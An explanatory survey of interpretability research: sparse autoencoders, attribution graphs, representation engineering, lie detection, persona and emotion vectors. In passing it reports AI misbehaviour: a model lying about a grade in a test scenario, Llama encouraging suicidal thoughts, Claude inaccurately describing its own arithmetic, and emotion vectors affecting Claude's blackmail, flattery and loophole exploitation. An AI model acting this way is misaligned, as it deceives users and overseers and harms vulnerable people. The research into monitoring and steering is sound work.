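Training can favour a neuron with two meanings over a neuron with one, because the second meaning can lower the model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts. For example, a model might have one neuron, which is either on or off, and be trained on text with four equally common features, A, B, C and D. The features never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right but has to guess between three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or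 about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

A neuron can therefore be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that limiting neuron activity would not produce language models whose neurons each respond to a single feature, so they turned to separating the features after training.

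### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. Researchers train it on the activations of a finished model, whose own weights stay the same. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this version, here in slightly simpler notation:

Encoder: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Decoder: x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

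Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖, averaged over many activations

To compute how active each feature i is, the encoder measures how strongly x points along a learned vector eᵢ, adds a learned constant bᵢ and sets negative results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction dᵢ by its activity and adding the results to a constant vector c. The sums run over all the features in the dictionary, which usually has many more features than x has numbers.

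The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. It forces the features to keep the information in x, but it isn't enough to find the right features. In the triangle above, the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts, so a decoder can rebuild (1, 0) perfectly from feature activities of (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) or (3, 2, 2).

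The second term, the sparsity penalty, is λ for the first solution, 4λ for the second and 7λ for the third, so training favours the first, in which only the feature that is really there is active. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activity and doubling every direction.

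The penalty makes features come out too weak. If one feature has a true strength of 1 and λ is 0.2, the loss for a learned strength f is (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which is lowest at f = 0.9. A larger λ makes fewer features active but also makes the reconstruction worse, and there is no agreed way to choose λ. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working and did not find one they trusted.

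*Towards Monosemanticity* uses a sparse autoencoder, a deliberately simple method. Recovering many sparse features from a few numbers is a hard mathematical problem, and a powerful algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating features.

Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which concepts its features should represent. They name the features afterwards, by looking at the text that activates them. The training also doesn't use the features' effects on the model's output, so researchers can use those effects to test the names independently.

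### What Anthropic found in 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and mainly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in this script, but it makes up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% when the feature is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron closely matched the feature, which draws on at least 27 neurons, and the most similar neuron responded to a mixture of other languages. The researchers also found a very similar feature in a second transformer they trained from a different random start.

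The researchers had picked the Arabic feature because it is easy to test. To see how typical it is, one of them rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at weak as well as strong activations, since many polysemantic neurons seem to represent a single thing when they fire strongly. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that he couldn't guess what a neuron represented. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The sample was small, at 162 features and neurons, and the rater had worked on the paper.

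An autoencoder might also find patterns in the text that have nothing to do with what the model learned. To check this, the researchers randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. They could make little sense of the features it found, apart from those for single tokens.

*Towards Monosemanticity* reports the least certainty about how much of the MLP the features explain. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the layer's activations, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from the MLP. A dictionary of 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. These figures count every feature, including those that no one can interpret.

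Larger dictionaries also split features into finer ones. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a code that writes computer data as letters and digits, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responds to base64 that contains ordinary text, which few people would have thought to look for. Because of this splitting, a dictionary has no obvious correct size. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list splitting among the method's open problems, along with features that change from one training run to the next.

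Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

One of the features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responds most strongly to direct references and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Other features respond to insecure code, flattery and deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, because a model may represent lying without lying itself. The largest dictionary also contained many useless features,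 with 65% never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. Researchers still dispute whether learned features detect concepts any better than simple probes.

### From features to attribution graphs

A dictionary lists what a model represents at one point in its computation, but it doesn't show how one feature leads to another. MLP neurons sit between the features of one layer and those of the next, and because these neurons are nonlinear, the effect of one feature on another depends on the rest of the input.

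*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) addressed this by building a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLP layers. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features approximate the MLP's computation instead of describing the result. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature that stays relevant for ten layers can then appear once instead of ten times.

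The replacement model is only an approximation, and its small errors can add up from layer to layer. To explain a particular answer, the researchers therefore build a local version that applies to one prompt:

1. They run the original model and record where each attention head attends and how the model rescales its vectors between layers. In the local version, both stay fixed at these values.
2. At every token and layer, they calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction and add it back as a constant, called an error node. The local version now gives exactly the same output as the original.
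3. They calculate how strongly each active feature, error node and input token directly affects each later feature and the possible outputs. These effects are the edges of the attribution graph.

With attention and rescaling fixed, everything between two features is linear, so the edge from a source s to a target t is a simple product:

edge(s → t) = activity of s × weight(s → t)

The weight is the sum of all direct routes from s's output to t's input, including routes through attention heads but not through other features. Suppose a feature for "ends in 6" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a later feature, and a feature for "ends in 9" has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1. Multiplying activity by weight gives edges of 3 and 2. If an error node contributes 0.5, the later feature receives a total of 5.5 before its own constant and nonlinearity are applied. In the local version,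 researchers can therefore say exactly how much of the later feature's input came from each source.

Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in. They show how much the unexplained part of the computation affects an answer, but not what produced that part. If the strongest path to the answer starts at an error node, researchers can't trace it back any further.

A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it by keeping the nodes that matter most to the output, directly or through other nodes. They first convert the weights of each node's incoming edges to shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether a weight is positive or negative, and then multiply the shares along each path. Suppose the answer gets 60% of its input from feature P, and P gets 90% of its input from feature Q and 10% from an error node. Q's influence on the answer through P is then 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, and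 the error node's is 6%. The researchers rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for, say, 80% of the total. They prune the edges in a similar way and usually group features with related meanings by hand, so the final diagram also depends on their judgement.

The graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer in a different way from the original. To check the graph, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as predicted. *circuit-tracer*, a free software library for building attribution graphs, lets users run these tests by setting a feature to any value. When Anthropic released the tools in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), it said the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

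Fixing the attention patterns is a serious limitation. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the crucial step was that earlier heads made the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". A graph with fixed attention would show "Mary" being copied, but not why the name movers attended to that name. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, and added this information to the graphs.

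### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

Jack Lindsey and his colleagues at Anthropic applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one case, they studied how the model completes "36+59=", which it could do by recalling a memorised answer or by carrying digits from right to left, as children learn to do.

The attribution graph instead shows two paths through the model. One path estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to numbers near 36 and numbers near 60, and they lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 lead to a feature that responds to this combination, like an entry in an addition table, and that feature leads to one for sums ending in 5. The two paths meet near the output, where the model combines the rough range with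 the last digit and answers "95".

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 fires in arithmetic problems and also in some lists of references, where the model has to predict a journal article's year from its volume number. This amounts to adding the volume number to the year the journal started. Researchers who tested the feature only on sums would have missed this.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That is the standard method in the texts it learned from, but the graph shows a different one, so asking a model how it calculates is not a reliable way to find out.

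The case is also one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph covers only one prompt, and a different sum may use other features. The graphs show only active features, so they are less helpful when a feature matters because it prevents an answer, or when the question is why a feature stayed inactive.

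Other groups have nevertheless adopted the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations.

### Changing the network or the unit

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both leave part of the original network's activity unexplained, and both require researchers to train and trust a second network. Two newer approaches try to avoid these problems.

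The first changes the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and researchers have fewer paths to trace. Bricken and colleagues had limited how many neurons could be active, but each neuron could still have thousands of connections.

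For each of several simple Python tasks, Gao and colleagues then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The circuits left in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, so the model can produce the matching mark.

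Few circuits are easier to read than this one, but weight-sparse transformers need much more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability. They are also new models, so understanding one doesn't automatically explain a model that people already use. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model together with translations between its activations and those of an existing dense model.

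The second approach, parameter decomposition, keeps the original network and splits its weights into components, rather than splitting its activations into features. Ideally, each component carries out one piece of the computation. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and their co-authors require that the components add up to the original weights, that the model need as few of them as possible on any given input, and that each be as simple as possible. Because the components account for all of the weights, the method doesn't need error nodes.

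Their first method was slow and sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses simpler components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. For every input, a small auxiliary network predicts how much each component matters. Training then weakens the components predicted to be unimportant by random amounts and penalises any change in the output, because a change means that at least one of them mattered. The method recovered the mechanisms of several toy models, including the model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues built. Toy models are useful tests because their mechanisms are already known, but they are much easier to explain than a language model.

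### Directions on both sides

In 2020, Olah and colleagues mostly studied single neurons. With sparse autoencoders and transcoders, directions that span many neurons became the usual unit of study. Zou and colleagues also represent concepts as directions, so mechanistic and top-down researchers now work with the same kind of object. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) presents sparse autoencoders and linear artificial tomography, the method Zou and colleagues use to read concepts, as two tools of the same field.

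The two approaches now differ mainly in what researchers do with a direction after finding it. In the addition case, a probe could probably find a direction for answers that end in 5, but it would not show that the model looks up the last digit separately from the size of the answer. Mechanistic researchers still want the connections between directions, which an attribution graph provides.

The two newer approaches share this aim but move away from the common unit. Single neurons can become interpretable again in a weight-sparse transformer, and parameter decomposition explains parts of the weights, which top-down researchers largely ignore.

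## The case for starting from high-level representations

Explaining a single behaviour mechanistically takes a great deal of work, and Zou and colleagues doubt that such explanations will ever together explain something like honesty. They propose starting from the concept instead, and using its pattern of activity to monitor the model or change its behaviour without first working out how the network computes it.

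### Networks as complex systems

Complex systems have so many interacting parts that studying the parts one at a time reveals little about the whole. They also have what Zou and colleagues call emergent properties, which are not found in the parts. One could in principle derive human psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a computer program from its machine instructions, but psychologists and programmers rarely find this useful. Zou and colleagues think the same is true of neural networks, so they want to study representations directly. They don't consider representation engineering a branch of mechanistic interpretability, just as biology is not considered a branch of chemistry.

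Andy Zou gave an example from physics in a talk called *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*. The particles in a gas move at random, yet one short equation, the ideal gas law, relates the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. For a fixed amount of gas, anyone who knows two of the three can calculate the third without tracking individual particles. Zou hopes to find similarly general rules for neural networks.

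Olah used the same law to argue for studying small parts, because the law fails when a gas condenses. Olah and Zou are both right about gases. But the random movements of gas particles average out, which explains why pressure, volume and temperature are enough to describe the gas. Zou gives no comparable reason why one direction should be enough to predict whether a model will lie. The analogy makes high-level rules plausible, but researchers have to find out by experiment whether honesty follows one.

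There is some evidence that networks develop high-level structure without being trained to. Zou and colleagues cite a model that was trained only to predict the next token in reviews but developed a neuron that tracks sentiment. They also cite chess networks that acquired a range of human chess concepts. They add that networks often keep working when researchers remove entire layers, and they consider this incompatible with a purely circuit-based explanation.

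### Safety without waiting for mechanisms

According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), both approaches aim to understand networks scientifically and create tools for monitoring and controlling them. Their proponents disagree about how much understanding these tools require. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic researchers hope to make networks safer once they understand them well enough, but think top-down methods can already achieve much of this. They add that safety engineers commonly work from the top down, because changing one small mechanism in a complex system can have unexpected effects elsewhere.

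In his talk, Zou compared interpretability with research on adversarial attacks, where people say that attacks on systems nobody uses don't matter much. He finds it interesting to discover rules in small models, but sees little effect on how developers monitor and control the large ones.

Zou's main example of a practical effect is circuit breaking. Developers identify the representations that lead to harmful output and train the model so that these representations break down whenever they occur, whatever the prompt. Despite its name, the method doesn't involve finding circuits. Zou's company, Gray Swan AI, held a competition in which the public tried to get models to produce harmful answers. He reported that 25 other models failed within about an hour, while some of the company's own models were still unbroken after a month. Zou was describing his own company's product, and he thought that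 people with access to the weights could probably still break it.

### From both levels to one

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Zou and colleagues argue that researchers should work on both levels and build "staircases" between them, a term they take from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, later became more critical of mechanistic research in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written with Laura Hiscott. They advise planning on the assumption that mechanistic research will not succeed, and call for giving it fewer resources but not for ending it.

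Hendrycks and Hiscott repeat the argument from complex systems. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the one next to it. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect researchers could write out a frontier model's reasoning step by step, and they doubt any explanation short enough to understand could cover a model that large.

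They also argue from the field's record, which they summarise as over a decade of effort with almost no returns. Their examples include:

- Images optimised to excite a neuron, which often look too abstract to interpret unless researchers pick out the best ones.
- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. In a 2020 study, the maps hardly changed when the researchers set some of the network's layers to random values.
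- A neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried a different dataset and the pattern disappeared.

They also cite the months that Google DeepMind researchers spent studying a single task in the Chinchilla model, and the company's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

Some of these examples are weak evidence against reverse-engineering. Saliency maps only mark parts of the input, so we can infer little about circuits from their failure. The BERT result concerns a single neuron, and by 2025 many mechanistic researchers had already stopped using single neurons as the unit to interpret. The AI Frontiers essay doesn't mention attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published earlier that year. Hendrycks and Hiscott's stronger argument is that nobody has shown that AI reasoning consists of steps people can follow. Ayonrinde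 and Jaburi, who are much more sympathetic to mechanistic work, agree that the field depends on assuming it does.

Emergence alone doesn't justify cutting mechanistic research, since a property can be worth studying at two levels. The case for cutting it depends on whether its record is really so poor and whether top-down methods do better.

### How to read a concept

Zou and colleagues find a concept's direction with linear artificial tomography, or LAT. They name it after brain imaging, and Zou and colleagues compare their approach to an MRI scan, which shows which areas of the brain are active during a task. It works like this:

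1. Choose contrasting stimuli. To find a concept such as truthfulness, the researcher puts various statements into a template that asks how much truthfulness each contains. To find something the model does, such as lying, the researcher gives it the same text under two instructions, for example to pretend to be an honest person and to pretend to be a dishonest one.
2. Run the model and record its activations at a given layer. For a concept, the default is the last token of the template, just before the model would answer. For a behaviour, the researcher uses every token of the response.
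3. Put the activations into pairs, subtract one from the other, and scale all the differences to the same length.
4. Find the first principal component of these difference vectors, which is the direction along which they vary most. This is the reading vector, v.
5. Score a new activation R by how strongly it points along the reading vector, which is the dot product Rᵀv.

Suppose a model with two-dimensional activations makes a statement about Mount Everest and one about Paris, each under both instructions:

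| Statement | Instruction | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | Honest | (5, 3) | 5.7 |
| Everest | Dishonest | (3, 2) | 3.5 |
| Paris | Honest | (2, 6) | 5.7 |
| Paris | Dishonest | (1, 4) | 3.5 |

The differences are (2, 1) for Everest and (1, 2) for Paris. They already have the same length, so scaling them wouldn't change the result. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation, and two vectors that point in similar directions don't vary much, so Zou and colleagues reverse every second difference. This gives (2, 1) and (−1, −2). The line between these two points runs in the direction (3, 3). Scaled to length 1, it becomes the reading vector, (0.71, 0.71). The first activation scores 0.71 × 5 + 0.71 × 3, or about 5.7.

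Any threshold between 3.5 and 5.7 separates the honest statements from the dishonest ones here, but neither coordinate could separate them alone. The first coordinate is higher for the dishonest statement about Everest than for the honest one about Paris, and the reverse is true of the second coordinate.

The subtraction matters because the topic affects these activations more than honesty does. If we had applied principal component analysis directly to the four activations, the first component would have been (0.71, −0.71), which separates Everest from Paris. Subtracting within each pair removes most of what the two activations have in common.

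Zou and colleagues usually need between 5 and 128 stimuli. They call the method unsupervised because it finds the direction without labels, which they consider an advantage when a model may know more than the people labelling its data. They still use labelled examples to choose the best layer and to set the direction's sign, since principal component analysis doesn't determine which end means "honest".

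### How to change a concept

Once researchers have a direction, they can use it to change the model's activations while it runs. Zou and colleagues use three operations. The last two columns show what each does to an activation that scores 2 and one that scores −2, if v has length 1:

| Operation | Formula | Score of 2 becomes | Score of −2 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction | R′ = R + v | 3 | −1 |
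| Amplifying by sign | R′ = R + sign(Rᵀv) v | 3 | −3 |
| Projecting the direction out | R′ = R − (Rᵀv / ‖v‖²) v | 0 | 0 |

Researchers can add a concept's vector, v, to a model's activations to strengthen the concept, or subtract it to suppress the concept. Addition pushes every activation the same way, so adding "harmful" to a chatbot could make it treat every request as harmful. Amplifying by sign instead adds v when the activation already points toward the concept and subtracts v when it points away, which exaggerates whatever the model already represents. Multiplying v by a larger number strengthens the effect of either method.

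Zou and colleagues compared amplifying by sign with simple addition on Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, using 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests. When they added a nonsensical string designed to get past the model's safety training, it refused only 16% of the harmful requests. Amplification raised this to 83% and addition to 81%, and with either method the model still followed 92% of the harmless requests. Against a hand-written trick, the model refused 84% of harmful requests with amplification and 78% with addition. When there was no attack, the share of harmless requests it followed fell from 94% to 88% with amplification and 86% with addition.

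A reading vector is the same for every input. To adapt the change to each input, researchers can run the text twice with opposite prompts, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and use the difference between the two activations, which Zou and colleagues call a contrast vector. A contrast vector is more effective than a reading vector, but takes over three times as much computation.

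They avoid this cost with representation tuning. Their version, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), adds small matrices to the model's attention weights and trains them until the model's activations on ordinary text are close to

R + αv

where R is the original activation, v is the contrast vector and α sets the strength. Developers can then merge the matrices into the weights, and the model needs no extra computation when it runs.

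Changing a high-level representation doesn't necessarily avoid the side effects that Zou and colleagues associate with changing small mechanisms. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B normally refused all of the harmful requests in one set, and it still did when the researchers added a direction for sadness. When they added a direction for happiness, it complied with all of them. They note that people also comply more when they are in a good mood, but someone who only wanted a more cheerful chatbot wouldn't want it to comply with harmful requests.

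### The honesty study of 2023

Zou and colleagues studied honesty in the most detail, using the chat versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 models. These models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

They distinguish truthful models, which don't assert falsehoods, from honest ones, which assert what they believe. A model that sincerely repeats a mistake is honest but not truthful. They tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models to repeat common misconceptions, and compared three ways of choosing between the possible answers. Standard scoring takes the answer that the model considers the most likely text. In the prompted version, the model rates the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-step scale from very low to very high. LAT ignores the model's output and scores its activations along a truthfulness direction. This is the percentage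 each method got right:

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Prompted | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| LAT, set 1 | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| LAT, set 2 | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 |
| LAT, set 3 | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

The three sets of stimuli for finding the direction are 50 questions from a science exam benchmark, five examples that the 13B model wrote, and six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with a true and a false answer. LAT beat standard scoring with all three, and the results were similar even though the sets were so small, which suggests that the direction doesn't depend much on particular questions.

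The advantage over prompting is less consistent. It is at least 22.8 percentage points for the 7B model and at least 6.7 for the 70B model. For the 13B model, the first set did no better than prompting, and the other two were only 2.8 and 3.9 points ahead. The 13B result with the first set also varied with the questions the researchers drew, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points across 15 trials.

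In a note on other question-answering benchmarks, Zou and colleagues explain how this can happen. LAT was more accurate on average than giving the model the same examples in its prompt, but a small fraction of runs did much worse. In those runs, the randomly sampled stimuli shared some superficial feature, and the first principal component captured that feature instead. The toy model above would have done the same if each pair had combined a statement about Everest with one about Paris.

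"Representation Engineering" concludes that the models knew the correct answers to many of the questions they got wrong, and were therefore being dishonest. The results support the weaker claim that the activations contain information about the correct answer that standard scoring misses. Standard scoring measures which answer is the most likely text, and a model trained on a lot of human writing may assign a high probability to a misconception after certain questions. Calling this lying also assumes that the truthfulness direction represents what the model believes.

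*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) presents another method for extracting linear representations of concepts. According to UC San Diego, where two of the researchers work, the results suggest that models contain more knowledge than their answers express. Radhakrishnan told MIT News that language models contain concepts that are "not all actively exposed", and that his team's method can activate them in ways that prompts can't.

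### Detecting lies and making models more honest

To study honesty as a behaviour, Zou and colleagues had models process true statements while pretending to be an honest or a dishonest person. The resulting direction distinguished the honest cases from the dishonest ones on new examples over 90% of the time. They then built a lie detector that adds up the scores from 20 middle layers at every token.

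In one test, the model was given a scenario in which a student gets a D−, throws out the teacher's gradebook, and is then asked, like the rest of the class, to report their own grade. The model first answered that it would admit to the D−. When told that it had to avoid a bad grade, it claimed a B+, and the detector responded more strongly. But the detector also responded to phrases in which the model's text only discussed what would happen if it lied. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. These detectors may therefore respond to a topic as well as an intention. Zou and colleagues left a thorough evaluation to later research.

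They also used directions to make the models more honest. To find these directions, they used general instructions that had nothing to do with TruthfulQA, and then repeated the test with standard scoring:

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Adding the reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Adding contrast vectors | 47.9 | 54.0 |

Contrast vectors raised the 13B model's accuracy by 18.1 points, a record at the time, whereas asking the models to be truthful hadn't helped. The reading vector raised the two models' accuracy by only 3.1 and 6.5 points, so a direction that is good for reading a concept isn't necessarily good for changing it.

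### Four grades of evidence

Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of experiment, which support different conclusions about a direction:

1. Correlation: the direction predicts the concept, ideally on new kinds of examples too.
2. Manipulation: strengthening or weakening the direction changes the model's behaviour compared with a baseline, which shows a causal effect.
3. Termination: removing the direction makes the model worse at the task, which shows that the direction is necessary.
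4. Recovery: after the researcher has removed the concept completely, putting the direction back restores the ability, which shows that it is sufficient.

They showed why this matters by comparing several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is. They gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B pairs of scenarios and used each direction to predict which was better. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, found the direction that predicted the answer most accurately, but strengthening or weakening this direction hardly changed what the model wrote. Another direction, the difference between the model's representations of "Love" and "Hate", predicted utility and changed the text, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The difference between the average activations for good and bad scenarios did best across the three tests, and principal component analysis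 also did well. They didn't run a recovery test.

Manipulation tests need a good baseline, because any large change to a model's activations can affect its output. Zou and colleagues used the opening lines of famous books to find a direction for memorised text in LLaMA-2-13B, and compared it with a copy whose numbers they had shuffled. The model normally completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting the direction reduced this to 37.9%, while the shuffled copy left it at 87.4%. Accuracy on the years of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2% when the real direction was subtracted, so the change mostly affected memorised passages rather than general knowledge. Strengthening the direction didn't increase memorisation, perhaps because the model could already complete most of the quotations.

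Most of their other experiments tested only correlation and manipulation. Together, these tests show that a direction correlates with a concept and can influence behaviour, but not that the model's normal behaviour depends on that direction.

### Persona vectors

Researchers still divide the field into reading and control. *REVEAL* (2026) does so too, but warns that the measured effect of steering depends on how researchers test it. The methods for finding directions have changed, however, and many researchers now simply subtract one average activation from another.

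In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues used this method for persona vectors, which represent character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It collects activations from responses with and without the trait, and the persona vector is

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

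In the Everest and Paris example, the honest activations average (3.5, 4.5) and the dishonest ones average (2, 3). The difference is (1.5, 1.5), which is the same direction as before, found without principal component analysis.

Developers can use a persona vector to monitor a trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait without retraining the model. This could help when fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) has changed a model's character in unwanted ways. Later researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions that psychologists use, and found that they could combine the vectors.

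Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used similar methods to study whole characters. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a bard or a ghost, and recorded the average activation for each role. They applied principal component analysis to these averages without specifying in advance which distinction to look for. In all three models, the main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that developers train chatbots to be. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and mostly fantastical characters such as ghosts and leviathans were at the other.

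Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activation across all the roles from the normal assistant's activation to get a direction they could use in any model. Steering away from the assistant made the models more willing to take on other identities, and stronger steering often made them sound mystical or theatrical. The models drifted away from the assistant even without steering, particularly when users were emotionally vulnerable or pushed a model to reflect on its own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

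Lu and colleagues addressed this drift with activation capping, which changes an activation only when its position along the assistant direction is outside the normal range, moving it to the nearest edge. If the lower limit were 4, a position of 3 would become 4 and a position of 5 would stay the same. Capping can be applied without knowing why the models drift, and Lu and colleagues report that it reduced harmful and bizarre responses without making the models less capable.

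### Emotion vectors in Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic researchers applied this approach to a more capable commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, studied 171 emotion words in the model, such as "calm" and "desperate". Olah is a co-author, so some mechanistic researchers also use top-down methods.

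For each emotion, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations from these stories, starting at the 50th token so that the emotion had time to become clear, and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text and projected them out of the vectors. They think some unrelated features probably remain.

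They also tested whether the vectors represent more than the wording of a text. In one test, a user says how many milligrams of Tylenol they have just taken for back pain, and only the number changes, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion vectors responded differently as the dose rose, which they would not do if they only detected emotional vocabulary.

Shou and Guan (2026) studied jealousy in eight models in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*. They were also worried that principal component analysis would pick up superficial features, so they used differences between averages. As another check, they added a placebo direction that should have nothing to do with jealousy, the difference between Tuesday and Thursday. If this direction had seemed to matter as much as a rival's success, the method would have been finding patterns whether or not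 they had anything to do with jealousy.

Sofroniew and colleagues next asked whether emotion vectors affect what Claude prefers. They had it choose between 64 activities, two at a time and in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. They used these choices to calculate an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

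Claude tended to prefer activities that more strongly activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and to disfavor those that more strongly activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74). This is evidence of the first grade. To get evidence of the second grade, they added an emotion vector while Claude read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 emotions they tested, the correlations from the first experiment predicted the effects of steering (r = 0.85).

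Sofroniew and colleagues report that the vectors also influence how often Claude blackmails people, flatters users or exploits loopholes in a task instead of doing it properly. They call these patterns functional emotions and stress that they don't imply that Claude feels anything. The vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, which may belong to the user or to a character in a story, rather than continuously tracking Claude's own mood. A high "desperate" score therefore doesn't by itself mean that Claude is about to act desperately.

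## The case for letting the task choose the method

Neel Nanda, one of the founding figures of mechanistic interpretability and the leader of Google DeepMind's team for it, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he no longer sees a path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. In December 2025, his team described its alternative in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues), which argues that researchers should pick a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and use the simplest method that solves it. That method might involve circuits, directions or just a well-chosen prompt. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

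### Why DeepMind's team changed course

The team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering but now thinks it is still far off. Networks often compensate when researchers remove a part, as GPT-2 small did when its backup heads took over from the name movers, so the results of such experiments are hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away. The behaviour that worries safety researchers most now comes from large models that reason at length and use tools over many steps, which is much harder to trace than the choice between two names. Networks designed to be interpretable seem unlikely to become efficient enough for frontier models.

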